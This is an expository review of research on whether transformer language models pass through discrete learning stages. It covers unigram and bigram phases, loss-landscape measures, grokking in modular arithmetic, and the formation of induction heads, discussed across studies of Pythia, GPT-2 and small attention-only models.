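# Evidence for discrete functional learning stages in transformer language models

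## What would count as a discrete learning stage?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Some models appear to learn to do this in steps. Early in training, their predictions reflect how often each word occurs. Later, they reflect which words tend to follow which, and later still, the models copy patterns from earlier in the same text. How we define a step strongly affects whether these count as real divisions of training or as convenient names for parts of a continuous process.

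### Training and the loss

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text the model puts out one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. If the token that actually comes next has probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$. The average over all positions and texts is the cross-entropy loss,

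$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} -\ln p_w\left(t^{i}_{k+1}\mid t^{i}_{1},\dots,t^{i}_{k}\right),$$

where $w$ stands for the model's parameters and the data are $n$ texts of $K$ tokens each. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 5000$, about 8.5 nats, and every fall of 0.69 nats means that the typical probability of the right token has doubled.

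Training starts from random parameters. At each training step, an algorithm takes a batch of texts, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at chosen steps. Most of the evidence about stages comes from comparing checkpoints, so a change that begins and ends between two consecutive checkpoints looks like a jump even if it was gradual.

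Later studies of training have largely adopted the description of the model's internals in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits.

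The layers are of two types, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one position to another. A head's attention pattern determines how much to take from each earlier position, and separate matrices determine what to take and how to add it at the destination. An MLP layer transforms the stream at each position separately. Much of the work on stages uses attention-only models, which are easier to analyze.

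Researchers usually compare models early in training with n-gram predictors, which predict the next token from counts of token sequences of length n. A unigram predictor ignores the context and gives every token its overall frequency. A bigram predictor uses only the current token, and a trigram predictor uses the last two. Elhage and colleagues worked out how limited depth restricts a transformer to predictors like these. A model with no layers between embedding and unembedding cannot move information between positions, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics. One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. Induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

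Deeper models can perform more complex computations, but this doesn't imply that a single deep model learns the simpler ones first during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to this. A two-layer, attention-only model of about 3 million parameters was trained for 50,000 steps, and its predictions matched bigram statistics first, then common longer n-grams, before induction heads formed.

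### Four things that go by the name of stage

A learning stage is an interval of training in which a model's behaviour or internal computation changes in one identifiable way, preceded and followed by periods of little change. Researchers look for that change in four places.

A stage can be defined by behaviour, as an interval in which the model's predictions come to match those of a simpler predictor. Testing for this kind of stage requires access only to the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, computed the cross-entropy between their model's predictions and bigram frequencies counted from the training data. This was lowest at about step 900, when it was only 0.3 nats above the minimum possible value, which is the entropy of the bigram distribution.

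Others look for a structural change in which a circuit forms, meaning a group of heads or neurons that together carry out a computation. They find evidence for this in the weights and attention patterns, such as how strongly a head attends to the previous token.

Stages can also be defined by the geometry of the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the model's parameters. Low points in the landscape differ in how many directions the parameters can move without changing the loss. Hoogland and colleagues tracked this property, called degeneracy, with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which falls as degeneracy rises. They placed stage boundaries at the plateaus of the LLC curve. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses sharpness instead, and identifies an early phase in which the model moves from sharper regions of the landscape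 to flatter ones.

The newest candidate would define a stage by the functions that updates change. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) starts from the few directions in parameter space along which recent updates have been concentrating. Moving the parameters slightly along one of these directions changes the model's internal state more for some inputs than for others. This pattern is a function of the input, called a functional mode. A stage would then be an interval in which the updates mainly alter one such function or a small set of them. Xu's networks do modular arithmetic, and this sense of "stage" is not an established way of dividing up a language model's training.

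One theoretical result gives some reason to expect these four kinds of change to occur together. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) constructs parameter settings at which a simplified transformer acts as a k-gram predictor, and shows that the gradient of the loss is nearly zero there. The gradient vanishes exactly only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large parameters. A model that came near such a point would predict like a short n-gram table and also learn more slowly, so a behavioural plateau and a geometric one would coincide.

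In actual training runs they diverge, most clearly in an arithmetic task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training data held 30% of all possible pairs. The network fitted these within about 1,400 passes through the data, while its loss on the remaining pairs stayed high. It began to get those right only after roughly 9,400 passes, a delay known as grokking.

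Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the finished network and found that it adds using sines and cosines at five frequencies. They then removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier checkpoints and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the removal raised this loss by a steadily growing amount, so the network was fitting the training pairs more through its general method for addition and less through memory. The intact network's training and test losses did not move during this period. The structure changed gradually, and only the behaviour changed suddenly, at the end. Because this measure depends on knowing the finished circuit, it could not have been used to predict the change.

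Hoogland and colleagues' language model is a milder example. The second-layer heads that become induction heads start to take input from what first-layer heads have added to the residual stream shortly after step 900. Their characteristic attention pattern appears only after step 8,500. The model's outputs do change in the meantime, since it is learning common n-grams, but the parts of the induction circuit start connecting well before the circuit has any measurable effect of its own.

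Geometry can mark out a period that no one has described behaviourally. In the same run, the LLC rose slightly between steps 17,000 and 50,000, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant accompanying change in behaviour or structure. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic case because the loss still fell by 0.34 nats over those steps, so the model was getting better at something their measures did not cover.

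The total loss can also hide changes in behaviour. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss along different directions of parameter movement and grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. They found sudden improvements on groups of related inputs while the overall curve stayed smooth. Their method falls somewhere between the behavioural and functional senses, since it is used to find which inputs a given parameter movement affects.

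### Four criteria

Since almost any curve has bends in it, a claim of discrete stages needs more than a bend. Four criteria make it testable:

1. The order of the changes recurs across random seeds.
2. Each transition is short compared with the interval between transitions.
3. The change can be described as a distinct computation.
4. Intervening on one stage affects later ones as the proposed account predicts.

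A random seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Hoogland and colleagues repeated their language model run with five seeds and found the same first four stages each time, though in three of the runs the last stage split in two. This is good evidence that the order is stable but poor evidence that the stages are discrete, because a learner that improved smoothly, learning common patterns before rare ones, would also show the same order in every run.

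Requiring a distinct computation excludes periods in which the model only gets better at what it already does. One way to check for a new computation is to test what information the model uses. In a transformer of this design, a positional embedding encodes each token's place in the text. When Hoogland and colleagues set this embedding to zero during evaluation, the loss hardly changed for checkpoints up to step 900, but it rose by increasing amounts for later ones. A bigram predictor doesn't need positions, but a predictor of longer n-grams needs them to identify the token immediately before the current one. The model had therefore begun to use different information. The period after step 17,000 has not met this criterion so far, regardless of how the LLC changes there.

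Intervention is the hardest criterion to meet. If induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token, then preventing those previous-token heads from forming should delay or block induction heads. Elhage and colleagues' finding that induction heads need at least two attention layers fits this prediction, though it compares whole architectures. Nanda and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Grokking happened much later with weaker weight decay and did not happen without regularisation. Because weight decay acts throughout training, this result shows what drives the process as a whole but doesn't isolate one stage. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal link between geometry and the other changes to future work.

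### Short on which axis?

Whether a transition counts as short depends on whether training time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. The length of an interval is the number of steps in it on a linear axis, and the logarithm of the ratio of its last step to its first on a logarithmic axis. A change that lasts 200 steps therefore has a logarithmic length of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ if it starts at step 100, but only $\ln 1.02 \approx 0.02$ if it starts at step 10,000, so on a logarithmic axis it looks gradual in the first case and abrupt in the second.

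The stage boundaries reported by Hoogland and colleagues show how much this matters over a whole run. The shares below are calculated from their step counts. The logarithmic axis starts at step 1 because it cannot include zero.

| Interval between boundaries | Number of steps | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | 900 | 2% | 63% |
| 900 to 6,500 | 5,600 | 11% | 18% |
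| 6,500 to 8,500 | 2,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | 8,500 | 17% | 6% |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | 33,000 | 66% | 10% |

The bigram stage takes up most of the plot on a logarithmic axis but only a thin strip at the left edge on a linear one.

Both linear and logarithmic time axes can make gradual learning look abrupt. A loss that falls by the same amount with every doubling of training time is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no stages. On a linear axis, the same curve drops steeply and then nearly flattens, which readers could easily mistake for a sudden transition followed by a plateau. A logarithmic axis, by contrast, compresses late changes, so ordinary ones look abrupt.

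True plateaus survive the choice. The two slopes of a curve $\lambda(t)$ obey

$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt},$$

so where one is zero the other is zero as well. Measured curves are noisy, however, and often flatten without becoming level, so in practice a researcher accepts any slope below some tolerance. The factor $t$ then matters, because a slope that passes as flat at step 40,000 on a linear axis may not pass on a logarithmic one. Hoogland and colleagues differentiate with respect to $\ln t$, on the ground that the loss and the LLC change less as training goes on. They acknowledge that the boundaries are sensitive to this choice, as well as to the tolerance, the smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints. They also describe their plateaus as brief pauses. Long stretches of change with short rests in between are nearly the reverse of what the criterion asks for,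 and a run could divide cleanly at its pauses without having any short transitions.

For this reason, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in raw training steps. They trained a character-level model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found that the statistics of the words it produced changed distinctly early in training, with no corresponding change in the loss curve. This answers the worry about logarithmic plots, but only for one early event in one small model. Claims of a discrete stage are safest when the transition is short on both linear and logarithmic axes. If it is short on only one, researchers need to specify which.

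### Circuits or functions

The central question is whether the stages of language models are functional subspaces (spans of a few functional modes) like those Xu found in modular arithmetic, or come from a different process. The answer affects whether training is best described in terms of circuits and features (the internal directions that stand for properties of the input) or in terms of functions over inputs. In Xu's networks, the dominant updates were spread almost evenly over the attention heads, yet for some tasks they had a simple pattern over the inputs. A search for circuits alone would have missed that pattern. Xu leaves the extension to language open because nobody knows beforehand which functions to look for there.

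## Do language models learn word frequencies first and word pairs next?

The n-gram predictors are obvious candidates for the functions that a language model learns, at least early in training, and researchers can measure how close each checkpoint comes to each of them. In the simplest kind of staged learning, a model would settle on the unigram distribution, then the bigram distribution, and so on. There is strong evidence that models approach these distributions in this order, but much weaker evidence that they settle on any of them.

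### Comparing a checkpoint with a table of counts

The most direct comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a context $c$, meaning the tokens so far, let $q_n(v\mid c)$ be the n-gram predictor's probability for token $v$, and $p_w(v\mid c)$ the model's. The divergence is

$$D(q_n\,\|\,p_w) = \sum_v q_n(v\mid c)\,\ln\frac{q_n(v\mid c)}{p_w(v\mid c)},$$

averaged over many contexts. It is zero only if the two distributions agree on every token. If a run visited the unigram solution and then left it, the divergence from the unigram predictor would fall to zero and rise again.

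Suppose a language has two equally frequent tokens, A and B, and each is followed by a copy of itself with probability 0.9. The best unigram predictor gives each token probability 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. The best bigram predictor gives a repeat probability 0.9, for a loss of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$ nats. Knowing the previous token therefore lowers the loss by 0.368 nats. If a model learns token frequencies first and token pairs next, its loss should plateau near 0.693 before falling to 0.325.

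The loss alone would not prove that the model had paused at the unigram solution. A model that gives repeats a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.692, almost the same as the unigram predictor's, because its loss is very high in the one case in ten where the token changes. Its divergence from the unigram predictor is 2.76 nats, so comparing whole distributions distinguishes the two.

A dip in the divergence can also be misleading if it is shallow. Suppose a model initially gives A a probability of 0.8 whatever came before, and its probabilities then move in a straight line to the bigram solution. Its divergence from the unigram predictor falls from 0.22 to 0.15 nats and then climbs to 0.51. The curve has a clear minimum, but the model never reached the unigram solution.

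Researchers also use two indirect measures: the model's loss on artificial text generated from n-gram counts, and the correlation, over many words of real text, between the model's log-probabilities and the n-gram predictor's. Correlation is easy to compute but ignores scale, so a model would score a perfect 1 even if its log-probabilities rose and fell in step with the bigram predictor's but varied only half as much.

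### The order of the peaks

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied Pythia, a suite of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI published with checkpoints from throughout training. They counted unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training corpus and generated text from the counts alone. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it, so the text lacks the longer patterns of real language. The lowest loss any predictor can reach on such text is its entropy, which is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text.

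On both kinds of text, the loss fell to a trough between steps 64 and 256, with the unigram trough coming first. It then rose until about step 1,000 because the models had started to rely on longer patterns, which the artificial text lacks, before falling again. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this second fall coincided with the appearance of in-context learning, where the loss drops from earlier to later positions in a text. The model may therefore have been working out the statistics of the artificial text as it read, and probably had not returned to n-gram prediction. On trigram text, the loss only flattened for a while. Different random seeds gave nearly identical curves.

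Belrose and colleagues ran a more demanding test on image classifiers. They edited pictures of one class so that the pixel averages and covariances matched those of another class. If a network relies on these simple statistics, it should assign the edited pictures to the second class. After 1,024 steps, one network did this for more than 40% of the pictures, compared with 10% for random guessing. Intervening on the statistics gives better evidence of what a network uses than observing a resemblance does. The language experiments removed the higher-order statistics but did not swap the lower-order ones.

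Models trained on real text learn in the same order. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different random seeds and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They computed the models' surprisal (loss in bits) on one million tokens in context and correlated it with the surprisal from n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model peaked near step 1,000, and the correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

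The models' output changed accordingly. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, they were producing short stock phrases, and 86.5% of completions contained "of the first".

The widest survey so far is Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's (2025) *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, which covers 1,418 checkpoints, including all the Pythia sizes and several GPT-2 models. They also trained 18 new models, with six seeds each of a transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). For each seed, the three architectures saw the same text in the same order. They scored every checkpoint on about 78,000 words, in sentences that none of the models had seen in training. In every model, the correlation between its predictions and n-gram probabilities peaked later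 in training for larger n. From step 80 onwards, the new models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more with one another, even across architectures.

Mamba and RWKV have no transformer-style attention heads, so the early learning order can't depend on circuits made of them. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-word prediction task itself may determine the order. However, their Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained for just 4,000 steps.

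Three papers from 2026 also found parts of this sequence. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* examines 154 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and reports that the rank correlation between surprisal and word rarity rises sharply after step 64, reaching 0.95 at step 128. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* uses only n-gram statistics from the corpus to predict how strongly two small Pythia models favour the right answer to factual questions. The best-fitting weights shift from unigrams towards bigrams and trigrams during training, and by the end the trigram weight is 2.7 to 4.9 times the unigram weight. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy found that Pythia's predictions fit human reading times best at around the point where they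 most resemble n-gram predictions.

These works agree on the order, but not on the schedule:

| Work | Models | Measure | Closest to unigram | Closest to bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia, 14M–12B | Loss on generated text | Steps 64–256 | Steps 64–256, after the unigram trough |
| *The Frequency Confound* | Pythia, 70M | Rank correlation | Step 128 | Not measured |
| Michaelov and Levy | Pythia, 14M–12B | Correlation | Before the bigram peak | Around step 1,000 |
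| Chang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M | Correlation | Around step 1,000 | After the unigram peak |

The schedules still differ when measured in tokens instead of steps. The GPT-2 models had been trained on about 33 million tokens at their unigram peak, while the small Pythia model had been trained on 268 million. Michaelov and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but that the larger of their two GPT-2 sizes went through them later than the smaller.

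The two measures also give different times for when Pythia is most like a bigram predictor, probably because they use different text. Once a model starts to use longer patterns, its predictions get worse on text generated from bigram probabilities, so its loss there rises at once. On real text, its predictions for common pairs may still be improving, and the correlation with bigram probabilities can keep growing. The date of a "bigram stage" therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

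### Through each solution, or only near it?

The models come quite close to the unigram solution. Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At the unigram peak, these predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. But the weight on similarity was already rising alongside the weight on frequency, whereas a pure unigram predictor ignores context.

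The text that the models generate is further evidence that they don't exactly match a unigram predictor. A unigram predictor can't produce a phrase like "of the first" over and over, because its predictions don't depend on the previous word. Chang and colleagues' models were repeating such phrases at step 1,000, about when they most resembled a unigram model, so they had started learning word pairs before they finished learning word frequencies.

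The match is looser for longer n-grams. For instance, the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues came no closer than 0.3 nats to the bigram distribution. Chang and colleagues write only that their models "loosely match" the n-gram predictors in turn.

A model's output might also look less like bigram prediction because the model has added other computations to a bigram computation that it still performs. Chang and Bergen (2025) tested for this in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They froze a model's parameters and trained a mask that keeps some and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask to make the remaining network reproduce bigram predictions with as few parameters as possible.

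Every model tested, up to 1 billion parameters, contained a subnetwork whose surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at more than 0.95. The subnetwork needed about 10 million parameters regardless of the model's size. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959, while the full model's correlation was only 0.632 at the end of training. Most of the subnetwork was in the MLP layers, with the largest share in the first. This makes sense because a bigram prediction needs no information from earlier positions.

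In the same Pythia model, the subnetworks matched bigram predictions best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. The model was still getting better at bigrams while its output moved away from them. The computation later became less compact. A subnetwork with half a million parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that later learning partly reuses the same parameters for finer predictions.

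Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with weaker bigram correlations in models with random, untrained parameters, so the mask training itself produces some of the correlation. This makes the step-4,000 peak less certain as a date for when the model has fully learned bigrams. However, their deletion experiments show that trained models do depend on the parameters in the bigram subnetwork. Deleting that subnetwork from a trained model raised the loss about as much as deleting a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's full predictions. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

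Frequency information also persists. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports a single direction in the internal state of trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that encodes the unigram distribution. It is absent at initialisation, and in Pythia it forms within the first few thousand steps. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a model's internal state. In two fully trained models, unigram log-probability was easier to predict than any of the bigram or trigram quantities tested. In the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, late checkpoints still gave frequent words more probability than their 5-gram statistics warranted.

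So these models keep their earlier computations and add to them rather than replacing one predictor with the next, which fits the additive residual stream. But by the end of training, larger models' predictions have moved further from those of low-order n-grams than smaller models' have.

### Frequent tokens go first

All of these measures are averages over many words, which models learn at different times. Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the point, on a logarithmic time scale, where its smoothed surprisal first falls halfway from chance level to its minimum. The token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in this age. Adding five other features, such as context length and part of speech, raised this only to 78%.

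The embeddings follow a similar pattern. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the vectors of frequent words settled sooner than those of rare words, and the 100 most frequent settled clearly sooner than the next 100. Each occurrence of a frequent word moved its vector less than each occurrence of a rare word moved its own, but frequent words occur so often that they still settled first.

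Leaving the unigram stage improves predictions overall but makes them worse for some tokens. Chang and colleagues picked out 122 cases that seemed to be learned very early but were very improbable given the four tokens before them. In 89% of these, the prediction was best during the first 1,000 steps and then became much worse. The model gave these tokens a modest probability while it relied mostly on frequency, and a lower one once it took into account context that favored other tokens.

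If a pattern's frequency determines when a model learns it, the model will probably learn common word pairs well before rare ones. Its predictions for many rare tokens may still be close to their overall frequencies when it is already using longer patterns elsewhere. The "bigram stage", when bigram correlation peaks, would then be the time when this mix of predictions as a whole is most like a bigram table.

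### A reliable order, without sharp boundaries

Michaelov and colleagues describe three phases. In the first, the weight on word frequency rises steeply while the weight on 5-gram probability stays at or slightly below zero. In the second, the frequency weight falls and the 5-gram weight rises. In the third, both level off. The boundary between the first two phases is a turning point in a curve, not a plateau. Their regression has no term for anything between unigrams and 5-grams, so it could not have shown a separate bigram phase.

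Pythia's checkpoints make it hard to time these stages more precisely. They were saved at powers of two up to step 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. A bigram peak "around step 1,000" could therefore lie anywhere from just after step 512 to just before step 2,000, and a short pause in that interval would not show up. The choice of time axis also matters, because the first 1,000 steps take up 0.7% of the run on a linear axis but 58% on a logarithmic one. The new models of Michaelov and colleagues, which have 73 checkpoints in 4,000 steps, show the same order at finer resolution.

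Belrose and colleagues' theory also predicts that lower-order statistics, such as token frequencies, affect learning first, but it does not require learning to finish with one order before it begins the next. They represent each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 elsewhere. The average of these vectors gives the token frequencies, and the averages of products of two entries give the pair frequencies, so n-gram statistics are the moments of the data (the mean, the covariance and higher-order moments). They then expand the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each moment. At the start of training, the terms for higher moments should be much smaller, so the lower ones should affect learning first. This argument motivates the prediction but does not prove it.

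There is better evidence of abrupt change in individual tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted each token's curve with a sigmoid,

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\left(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\right)\right],$$

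where $\tau_i$ is the time of the drop, $\Delta_i$ its size and $\lambda_i$ its sharpness. Most of a token's improvement came in one short interval, with a plateau on either side. The timing was similar in runs with different seeds. The drop times were spread over the whole of training, with many early and progressively fewer later on, and adding up the drops reproduced the smooth overall loss curve.

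A sigmoid can describe only one main transition, so these fits would miss cases where the model got better at predicting a token first by learning its frequency and again by using its context. But they show how learning can be abrupt for each token and smooth for the model as a whole. A sharp boundary between a unigram stage and a bigram stage would require a large share of tokens to change at about the same time, and the wide range of word frequencies in natural language makes that less likely. On artificial grammars, where researchers can make the rules equally common, transformers go through a distinct early stage of trigram learning, according to *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026).

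## How suddenly do induction heads form?

Models learn n-gram statistics token by token, but an induction head applies one rule to every pair of tokens. Once a model has that rule, its predictions can improve wherever a text repeats itself, so an abrupt change is more likely when induction heads form than when a model learns n-gram statistics. Researchers do find an abrupt change when induction heads form, but it is less clear how many separate changes contribute to it.

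### From "A B … A" to B

When a text contains the token A followed by B, and A later appears again, an induction circuit predicts B in two steps.

In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from B's position to the preceding token, A, and adds information about A to the residual stream at B's position. The stream there now encodes both that the current token is B and that A came before it.

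The second step happens at the later A, in a later layer. Every attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ at each position $j \le i$, and attends most to positions where $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large. The induction head's query encodes the current token, A, and its keys encode what the previous-token head has written. The query therefore best matches the key at B's position, which is marked "preceded by A". The head copies B from there to the output, which raises B's logit.

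Induction heads need at least two attention layers because a first-layer key depends only on the token at its own position, so B's key would contain no information about the token before it.

This account comes from Elhage and colleagues. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for such heads in a much wider range of models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They published their results alongside a replication on two-layer attention-only models by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the result with removing the head. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens recovered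 another 10%, so real induction heads do somewhat more than follow the simple rule.

Some models also produce the same result with a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit in which one head finds the earlier A and copies its position, and a second head attends to the token after that A. Tests of copying behaviour alone can't distinguish the two circuits.

### Scoring the heads and the ability

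To find induction heads, researchers feed a model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, n-gram statistics are no help in predicting the second copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching score of a head as

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_{i,\;i-n+1},$$

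where $n$ is the length of the sequence and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to position $j$ from position $i$. The token at position $i$ first occurred at $i-n$, so $i-n+1$ is the position of the token that followed it. A perfect head scores 1. With $n=50$, a head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014.

The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

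They measure in-context learning itself with a score: the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when the extra context helps the model. A score of −0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. This definition of in-context learning is broader than few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains worked examples of a task.

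Because the in-context learning score is a difference, it can also change for reasons unrelated to induction. Removing most of the non-induction heads in a small attention-only model seemed to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the damage to ordinary prediction left more tokens that context could help predict.

### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. Their small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and their full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens, the difference had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Some heads' prefix-matching scores also rose sharply between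 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

The loss curve has a visible bump when induction heads form. It steepens for a while before flattening again, whereas it flattens steadily throughout the rest of training. One-layer models form no induction heads, show little in-context learning and have no bump in their loss curves.

The effect on individual tokens fits the proposed mechanism. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

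In the small models, induction heads formed somewhere between 1 and 3 billion tokens into training. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so roughly 40 checkpoints cover that range and the shape of the curve is clear. A single transition that took up the whole range would last a fifth of the 10-billion-token run, which is quick compared with the long flat stretch afterwards but not instantaneous.

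The evidence for large models is much weaker because their checkpoints were saved only each time the step number doubled. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so at most a couple of checkpoints fall inside it. Olsson and colleagues list this low resolution among the reasons for caution.

### Do the heads cause the ability?

That two things appear together doesn't show that one produces the other. Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed one head at a time and measured what the model lost. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In models with MLPs, part of the ability could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes the ablations harder to interpret. They didn't ablate the full-scale models at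 all, because of the cost. They rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later work on larger models fills only part of the gap. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from three fully trained models of about a billion active parameters. Accuracy on a synthetic induction test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia and from 1% to zero in OLMo, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.3%. The two-step circuit predicts these drops,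 but the test is weak because accuracy was so low to begin with.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out a more basic limitation of ablating a finished model. Ablation shows that the model needs the heads at that checkpoint, but not that their formation caused the ability. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the heads as they form.

Olsson and colleagues did this by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at every position with the key from the position before:

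$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha^h$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. B's key now contains information about A without any help from an earlier head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

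This result also bears on a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues raise, that the transition may be when a model first learns to combine its layers, with induction heads just one of many results. A one-layer model has only one attention layer, so it has none to combine, yet it went through the transition once its keys included information about the previous token. Small models therefore seem to need that information, rather than a general ability to combine layers. Large models can combine heads in many other ways, and the experiment does not rule out that some of these form at the same time and matter more.

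### Building the circuit from ready-made parts

The smeared key supplies one part of the circuit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied the parts one at a time. Their method, clamping, holds chosen activations from the first training step at the values a finished component would produce, while the rest of the network learns normally.

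The experiments used a small artificial task. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the two characters. The network has to give the label that followed that character earlier, so the image corresponds to A and the label to B. The labels are drawn at random for every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The network is a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in its second layer.

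Training begins with a plateau. Only two of the five possible labels occur in the sequence, and the network first learns to divide its probability between them, which gives 50% accuracy. Then, as induction heads form, the loss drops and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

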